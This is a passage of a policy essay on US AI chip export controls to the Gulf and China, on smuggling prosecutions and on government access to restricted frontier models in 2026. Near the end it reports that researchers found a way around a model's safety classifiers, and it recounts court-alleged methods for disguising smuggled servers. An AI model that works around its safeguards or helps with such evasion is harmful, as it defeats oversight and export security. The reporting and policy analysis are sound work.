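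Huawei had few AI chips to export in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported the next month that Huawei had offered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips but had not completed a deal. Based on published speeds, one GB300 is at least as fast as six 910Bs. An order of 3,000 910Bs would therefore equal at most 500 GB300s, compared with the 35,000 that Washington approved for G42.

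Huawei has expanded since then. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that it planned to make about 600,000 of its better 910C chips in 2026. A GB300 is about three times as fast as a 910C, so Huawei's entire planned output would have matched about 200,000 GB300s. That is less than half of what the UAE alone was promised each year under the framework, and China's own developers wanted those chips too. Actual output could differ from the plan, and newer Huawei chips are faster, but the gap was large enough that Huawei would still have fallen short even if these figures were well off.

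The argument is stronger for smaller projects, and the Gulf's actual orders have been much smaller than its announcements. In October 2026 Humain planned 84 megawatts of capacity with about 27,000 Nvidia chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. If the chips are spread evenly across the capacity, about 11,000 remain for other customers. If the chips are as fast as GB300s, Huawei would need about 33,000 910Cs to match those 11,000, which is a large but possible order.

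Even so, Humain would have to accept slower chips that use more electricity, and adapt its software to them. It would also lose its American customer, which could hardly use Huawei hardware without upsetting Washington. If the United States had refused to sell at all, China could have taken some Gulf business, but it could not have offered a good replacement for the campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States could also require safety tests or security audits and still sell the chips.

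### The case for the deals

Sacks's other main argument was that the Gulf could keep American chips secure. He pointed out that the chips sit in racks that weigh about two tons, so inspectors can visit a data centre and count them. This is a good answer to concerns about smuggling, but it does not address remote access, which does not require moving any chips.

American companies would also run most of the chips under the 2025 framework. This would give Washington more control than it would have over a data centre run entirely by G42, because it can give orders to Microsoft or OpenAI under American law. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and plenty of capital. The Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) emphasised the new revenue for American firms.

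G42's break with China is probably the strongest evidence for the deals. Washington got a company with close ties to a foreign government to change its suppliers and investments, which a flat ban on chip exports could not have done. But Washington got this concession in 2024, when every chip still needed a licence, so it supports selling with conditions more than it supports the July rule.

### The case against

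Just Security mainly objects that the United States gave up control over computing power and asked for little in return. The American government now has less information about data centres in the UAE and less legal authority over them, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. Other countries will want the same treatment, starting with Saudi Arabia and Israel.

The war also puts data centres at physical risk. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline when the July rule came out. Just Security estimates that a six-month construction delay, 10 per cent higher building costs and war insurance would together make a data centre less profitable in the UAE than in the United States. Damage to a data centre is mostly a commercial problem, but if a government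 lost control of one during a war, it could also lose the models stored there.

Critics in Congress have focused on the president's family business. Besides approving G42, BIS said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm also chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon. MGX had used USD1, a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company World Liberty Financial, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The issuer of such a currency normally holds the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the coins stayed in use.

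Sheikh Tahnoon had also bought a stake in World Liberty worth about $500 million before Commerce approved G42's chips in November 2025, according to Just Security. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule. The White House has denied that the president has conflicts of interest.

The order of events doesn't prove that the payments bought the approvals. The Commerce Department kept G42 waiting for months after the investment, and the UAE offered other things that an American government might want. But the payments make it hard to tell whether officials set the terms in the public interest. They also show a weakness in the standard bargaining models, which assume that a government has a single set of interests. If a buyer can enrich the people who decide, it may get easier terms even without a rival supplier.

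Congress could make the terms harder to relax by writing them into law, as it did with Turkey and the F-35. No such law protected the Gulf chip conditions, and BIS could change them without seeking public comment. In November 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill.

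### Why Washington relaxed its terms

Fear of Chinese competition probably helped to end the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Sacks and the industry both cited that competition, and the administration wanted other countries to buy American technology. If so, that fear weakened the terms even though Huawei could not yet supply many chips. Washington would then have overestimated buyers' alternatives, as the Stimson Center argues it does in arms sales.

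Competition explains the July 2026 rule less well. BIS explained its decision at length in the Federal Register, discussing Iran, trade, investment and the UAE's own export controls, but it did not mention Chinese suppliers. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* likewise described the chip access as a reward for military help. The administration had openly cited fear of Huawei for a year, so embarrassment would not explain why BIS left it out.

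Saudi Arabia could approach Huawei as easily as the UAE could, yet its companies still need licences for advanced chips. If Chinese competition had been the main reason for the change, the United States would probably have made Saudi Arabia a similar offer. The UAE differed from Saudi Arabia in its support during the war, its campus agreement and its links to the Trump family's business, and each of these is a more plausible explanation.

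The UAE's bargaining position had also worsened by the summer of 2026. War had made its data centres riskier and more expensive, and its companies had waited more than a year for chips that the framework had led them to expect. Emirati leaders complained about the United States, but MGX's most prominent alternative was a data centre near Paris in which Nvidia is a partner. If the United States had been responding only to the UAE's alternatives, it could have kept its terms or tightened them. It relaxed them instead, which suggests that it wanted something in return other than the UAE's decision not to buy from China.

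The United States was therefore mostly trading away its own export controls. Competition from other suppliers can't explain the absence of safety conditions either, because Washington apparently never asked for any, even when it had the most leverage. Successive administrations used that leverage to get other things. From 2023 to 2025, they could have required G42 to test its most powerful models before release, or to let American or British experts examine them. Such tests would have cost little compared with a data centre, and the UAE had no comparable supplier to turn to.

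One reason the United States did not require safety conditions may be that the Gulf states were not close to building the most dangerous models. Just Security notes that most of their recent AI deals concern applications such as banking and industrial software. American developers that run their models in Abu Dhabi also remain subject to American law. But Gulf officials had hoped the chips would let their companies train frontier models, and an approved company can now buy chips for that purpose without accepting any American safety condition. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives Washington another chance to ask for one, though so far it has asked only that the company become American.

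## Do chip controls on China hold when licences are traded and enforcement is weak?

Washington wrote most of its conditions on chip exports to the Gulf to keep the chips away from Chinese companies. In the same period, it began selling permission to supply those companies directly. Nvidia was to give the government a share of its revenue from the H20, a weaker chip, and later to pay a 25 per cent tariff on the much stronger H200. Meanwhile, smugglers took advanced chips to China.

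### How an export licence works

An exporter first checks whether a chip is on the US control list, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which consults other departments. Officials normally refuse an application under a "presumption of denial", but weigh it individually under "case-by-case review". A licence can carry conditions that continue after delivery, such as limits on who may use the chips. The rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because their production depends on American technology.

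BIS agents investigate suspected breaches. The bureau can fine a company or cut it off from American goods, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

A condition deters people only if the penalty they expect for breaking it is larger than the profit. Suppose a broker can earn $200,000 by diverting a server to China and would lose $2 million if investigators found out. Diversion is profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. If the chance is only 2 per cent, the penalty has to be above $10 million to deter the broker.

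Weak enforcement also limits the licence conditions the United States can impose on buyers who would rather buy legally. Suppose a chip costs a Chinese company $30,000 with a licence and $45,000 from a smuggler. The company will accept licence conditions that cost it up to $15,000 a chip. If smuggling gets easier because shipments go unpunished, and the black-market price falls to $33,000, the company will accept conditions that cost it only up to $3,000 a chip.

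### Fifteen per cent of the H20

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay just within the export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so Washington's first gain from relaxing this control was unrelated to AI.

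In August, President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and that he had first asked for 20 per cent. Nvidia's competitor AMD accepted the same rate for a similar chip.

The arrangement had a doubtful legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. A payment made to get a licence is very close to a fee, even if the government calls it voluntary. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

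The deal raised little money because the Chinese government discouraged purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Even if all those chips went to China, the US government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

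### Twenty-five per cent of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure of processing power that the US Bureau of Industry and Security uses. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

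This time the charge was an import tariff. The day before the rule, Trump ordered a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not for use there, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers incur the tariff because they have to pass through the United States to qualify for the easier review. That review applies only to exports from the United States, and an American laboratory must first test a sample of each shipment there. Customs often refunds duty on re-exported goods, but EY (2026) notes that this tariff allows no such refund.

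The tests have a security purpose. They measure a chip's speed and memory to confirm that it is no more powerful than the licence allows, and they do not assess the behaviour of any AI model. A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably run the same checks, so the tariff may be part of the reason for the detour.

The exporter must also certify several other things:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and the exports will not use factory capacity needed for American orders.
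- Total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.
- The sale does not break the separate rules against military users and uses.
- The buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter will list remote users from China and several other countries.

The first two protect American supply and the American lead in computing power, and the others are ordinary security conditions. The rule does not require a Chinese developer to test a model or limit its release.

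Washington approved AI chip sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, roughly two dozen firms had clearance to buy or handle H200s, a larger group that includes server assemblers.

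Officials may not have known all of these firms well. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had cleared to build H200 servers. Its listed Beijing address was an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records connected two of its main owners to Wise Road, an investment firm the United States blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. The newspaper had already found an apparently unused office at another approved firm. BIS said that it reviews every application for national security risks. An empty office doesn't prove diversion, but a company's promise to screen remote users gives little assurance if the company can't be found at its listed address.

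### China holds back the chips

The Chinese government has limited H200 sales more than US conditions have. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). In November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the main remaining obstacle was Beijing's approval.

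Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the price of $27,000 per chip reported early in the year, those sales would be about 89,000 chips, and the stockpile in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpiled chips as sales or the stockpile was smaller than reported.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why. In early December the American licensing policy was still in place, but Nvidia had not announced any new shipments.

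The halt keeps H200s out of China for now, as the old American policy did. But the United States has already permitted the sales, so Beijing can end the halt whenever it decides that supplying its developers matters more than protecting its chip makers' market.

### What a price does to a security condition

Charging for a harmful sale can make sense if the charge matches the harm. If selling a chip to China does $10,000 of harm to American security, a $10,000 charge will stop every sale that is worth less than that to the buyer and seller combined. But setting the charge this way requires an estimate of the harm, and Trump's account of bargaining down from 20 per cent to 15 does not suggest that anyone made one for the H20. A percentage charge also depends on what customers will pay for a chip, which may have little to do with what they could do with it. And the money does not undo the harm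 unless the government spends it on protection.

A charge on sales also gives the government a reason to approve more of them. On $2.4 billion of chips, a 25 per cent tariff would bring in up to $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price, more than twice BIS's annual budget. The officials who judge security risks don't receive the money, but the president, who can overrule them, has presented the revenue as a success.

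Once Washington has sold a permission that it used to refuse on security grounds, Chinese negotiators can reasonably ask what they would have to offer for the next one. They had already obtained a similar concession in 2025. That September, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted firms to companies that those firms mostly own. A few weeks later, under a trade truce, it suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025), while China suspended new limits on rare-earth exports.

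There is a case for paid licences. A legal supply takes business away from smugglers, and licensed chips come with records of who bought them. The controls have also narrowed without disappearing, since the United States still refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China. But the H200 was also barred until December 2025, which makes it harder to believe that the Blackwell ban will last.

### Dummy servers

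The best-known estimate of smuggling, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Licensed sales in their best reported quarter were $2.4 billion, which would buy fewer than 140,000 H200s, so smuggling may have supplied more chips in a year than the licensed trade did in that quarter.

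The court cases are better evidence of the alleged smuggling methods than of their scale. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. The prosecutions have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but in one a court excluded key evidence. In a case in Tampa, Florida, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. Exporters in a Los Angeles case labelled their shipments as bound for Malaysia or Singapore, where exports did not require licences at the time. In Houston, prosecutors allege that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

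The most elaborate case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In August 2025 its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer in Southeast Asia. One of the auditors was away at the time, staying with a buyer. Prosecutors allege that the inspected servers were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. If each real server held eight chips, as is common, the shipment contained nearly 17,000 chips.

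Commerce inspectors were due that December. According to the indictment, a recording from the day before the inspection shows a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. In November 2026, he pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to help prosecutors. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

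Counting racks, as David Sacks suggested for data centres in the Gulf, would not have exposed this scheme. An inspector would need to switch the machines on and check that the chips inside match the invoice.

Taiwan has also brought cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, had reached China. The United States doesn't license the B300 for China, so the H200 trade was not a substitute for it.

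On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the committee he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That statement covers what Nvidia believed, but US export rules also count awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge, so investigators can still ask what the company should have noticed. Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that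 Nvidia was investigating.

### The bureau that has to catch them

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, which Congress raised to about $235 million for 2026. With that money and 500 to 600 staff, the agency has to cover every kind of controlled civilian technology, from machine tools to chips. In 2025 a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region many of the smuggled servers passed through.

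Former officials say enforcement lacks will as well as staff. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) alleges that Lutnick and his aides obstructed investigations. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes one former official from the CBS report as saying, "Cases died inside Commerce." According to CBS, dozens of cases nearly halted in 2025, and frustrated investigators began passing them to the FBI.

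A month earlier, a BIS spokesman had responded to the *New York Times* investigation by saying that the agency imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. These claims and the allegations can both be true, because the penalties cover all kinds of exports and new officers can't help much if their superiors hold back cases. But the allegations come from former employees who may have other grievances, and the Justice Department brought several chip cases in the same period.

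Lutnick is due to answer questions from the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily. It also reports that Trump phoned Huang twice during the weeks in November when Huang was out of his job, and that Vice-President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. An administration this close to Nvidia will find it harder to investigate Nvidia's customers.

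Confusion about the rules also made enforcement harder. When the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some exporters doubted whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had never lapsed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether their policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-owned firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The year of uncertainty also gives smugglers a defence, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant knew an export was illegal.

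### Licences for five transit countries

In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Before that, the exporters in the Los Angeles case could avoid applying for a licence by naming Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Now they would have to identify the buyer to BIS before shipping. The rule came with the same limit on Chinese companies' remote access that applies in the Gulf. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide access above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

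Buyers with headquarters in the United States don't need a licence, though the exporter has to report the sale. This exemption spares the large cloud companies a lot of paperwork, but it also gives smugglers a reason to set up American companies, as some did with Janford Realtor. The reports will help only if BIS has enough staff time to review them.

The rule may not last, because Trump could trade it away in negotiations with China. BIS issued it on 16 November, as he set off for a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) points out that Trump often takes action against China shortly before such meetings, and that Lutnick was under pressure over smuggling. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow the H200 sales.

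### Chips that report their location

Some members of Congress want to use technology built into chips to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include location verification and exporters to report suspected diversion.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A round trip to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take 30 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A slow network can make a chip look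 farther away than it is, but not closer, unless someone has extracted the key.

A smuggler can disconnect the chip. Its failure to respond is a warning, but an investigator still has to follow it up. The method also can't detect a Chinese company using a chip in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip is where it is supposed to be.

Nvidia objected in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building backdoors or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s government scheme for access to encrypted calls that failed partly because researchers found flaws in it. Nvidia also had a commercial worry, because China's regulator had cited the American tracking proposals when it questioned the company about the H20.

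Reber's argument is strongest against a kill switch, which would let an attacker shut down thousands of data centres. A location check carries much less risk because it only has to respond to a query, although any added code can have flaws. Nvidia has since built a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate helps to detect and prevent smuggling. But Nvidia introduced it as optional software, and a smuggler will not choose to install it. There is still dispute over whether the check should be compulsory and, if it is, who should pay for the sales Nvidia might lose in China.

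### Have the controls helped Chinese chip makers?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export controls are self-defeating. In his view, Chinese developers who can't get American chips buy from Huawei and other local firms, which use the revenue to make better chips. Developers adapt their software to those chips, and eventually the United States has nothing left to withhold. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

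The first part of this argument is probably right. Controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they had considered inferior, and James describes those chips as having cornered the market by August 2026. But Beijing was subsidising its chip industry well before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, so some of this shift would have happened anyway.

The H200 tests the other part, that selling chips would slow the process down. The United States offered a far better chip than Huawei could supply in quantity, and Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing held back most of the shipments to protect its own industry. Relaxing the control did not restore China's dependence on Nvidia. The offer may have come too late, as Huang could argue, because the controls had already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. That bears on what Washington should have done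 in 2022, but it gives little reason to sell more chips now.

Market share is also a poor guide to how much computing power China has, because Huawei can win nearly all of a market that is short of chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who favours the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia that year. He expected the figure to fall to 4 per cent in 2026 because Nvidia was improving faster.

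"What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

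Comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the countries, because China may spread its chips over more locations and its developers also use smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which neither estimate counts. Part of the gap also comes from separate controls on chip-making machines and memory, which would still hold Huawei back even if Nvidia sold freely. But all of this evidence points to a large remaining shortage, which 600,000 H200s, equal to about four million H20s by BIS's measure of processing power, would have partly relieved.

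Chinese developers therefore still want chips that the United States can withhold, at least until Huawei can make enough of its own. That shortage would give Washington leverage if it wanted Chinese developers to test their models before releasing them. So far, it has used this leverage to obtain magnets, a 15 per cent share and a 25 per cent tariff.

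## Which governments got access to restricted AI models in 2026, and on whose terms?

Chip controls take months or years to affect what a rival can do with AI, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, a government can cut off access within hours, as the United States did in June 2026. That year several governments wanted the same few models, which developers considered too dangerous to offer to everyone. Each government's access and influence depended mostly on whether it could give the developer orders. The United States got the safeguards on one model changed, and for a few days it decided who could use another. Britain tested models early, while the EU waited months to use Anthropic's. There is no public sign that any government paid for priority.

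### Fifty organisations get Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic thought it too risky for public release, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

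Governments and banks abroad soon asked for the model too. The US government already had access because the National Security Agency was among the early users, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

Anthropic then planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan because of security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

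The security concern is that each new organisation is another place where someone could misuse the model. Capacity is a concern because a customer who uses the model on the developer's servers takes up chips. The auction examples left this out by treating access like a copy of the weights, which a developer can supply to one more customer at almost no cost. If chips are short, access for a foreign bank can mean slower service for an American agency. A home state then has a reason to keep other users out even if it isn't afraid of them.

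The White House seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many organisations as it had proposed in April. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

### OpenAI makes Brussels an offer

By the middle of May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access. OpenAI then offered the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for finding and exploiting software flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in writing and said the company had begun contacting member states, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

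The Commission used the offer to put public pressure on Anthropic. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, praised OpenAI for coming forward and said the same result would be "an ideal outcome" for the Anthropic talks. But when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, Regnier avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. So it isn't certain that Anthropic had refused a request. The company had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

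In this case, one government, the European Commission, faced two suppliers, and competition between them favoured oversight. Arms buyers used rival suppliers to escape conditions, but the Commission wanted to examine the product more closely, and OpenAI could please it by allowing this. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to help, since the Commission would gain powers in August to enforce the EU's AI Act against it.

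However, the offer left OpenAI in control. OpenAI chose which model to offer and when, and it could presumably end the access later. The Commission also hadn't decided which of its bodies would use the model, and Regnier gave no details when a reporter asked how they would keep it secure. A developer worried about misuse can reasonably ask for those security details before granting access.

### Britain, Japan and India

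By May, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview directly, but no EU authority had. The institute also tested Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June. It has no legal power to demand access to models. It got early access because its staff are good at finding weaknesses and because developers chose to work with it.

That arrangement looked less secure by September. Anthropic reportedly excluded the institute from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). One omission doesn't prove that the relationship has broken down, but under a purely voluntary arrangement a government has to request access to each new model, and the developer can refuse.

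There is less evidence about Japan and India. Anthropic did not name the countries in its June expansion, but Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists both, along with Canada, Australia, France, Germany and South Korea. If the list is right, some organisations in Japan and India could use Mythos Preview to check their own software. That would help protect both countries, but a power company's use of a model does not let its government test the model before release or influence its safeguards.

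The newspaper also cites a *Financial Times* report that ENISA and NATO were among the new partners, but the EU was still negotiating over Mythos that summer. Perhaps the report was premature, or ENISA got the preview but not the stronger Mythos 5 that soon followed.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of it. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both versions, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide.

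Bloomberg published the order four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide" or giving them to a foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One lets Commerce put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

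Neither ground is likely to support so broad an order. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets back an answer and never sees the weights or source code.

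The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of the model's answers (distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt finished software, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

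Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, leaving the main legal question unresolved. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

Anthropic disagreed with the order in public but obeyed it and negotiated. Bargaining theory suggests why. The even split in the earlier examples assumed that both sides could wait equally well. In Rubinstein's model with very short rounds, the developer's share of the gain is

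g / (d + g)

where d is the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to the developer and g is the same rate for the government. If delay hurts the developer three times as much, it gets a quarter of the gain instead of half. Anthropic was losing sales on its newest models and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, while the government was losing little. An order that might fail in court after several months can still be powerful if disobeying it risks criminal penalties and obeying it costs money every day.

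Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials. Dario Amodei stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline for four more days, although it had the stronger safeguards. Officials may have restored Mythos 5 first because they trusted a short list of users more than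 they trusted any classifier.

During those four days, the US government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, a choice Anthropic had made itself in April. Foreign governments had no part in it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What Washington got for lifting the controls

The most concrete result was a change to Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 then passes them to an older model. Since every customer got the new classifier, the US government had in effect set a safety condition for users around the world.

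It is less clear how much this improved safety. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, on the software flaw from the Amazon report, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit it. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old safeguards and the new ones "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in showing that the original model was safe, but if its account of CAISI's view is accurate, the government had shut down a product whose safeguards its own testing body considered strong.

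Anthropic's promises about future models may matter more. It agreed to give officials earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to their safeguards, to assign staff and computing capacity to help test them, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Testing before release can find a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas the June order came after the launch. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years.

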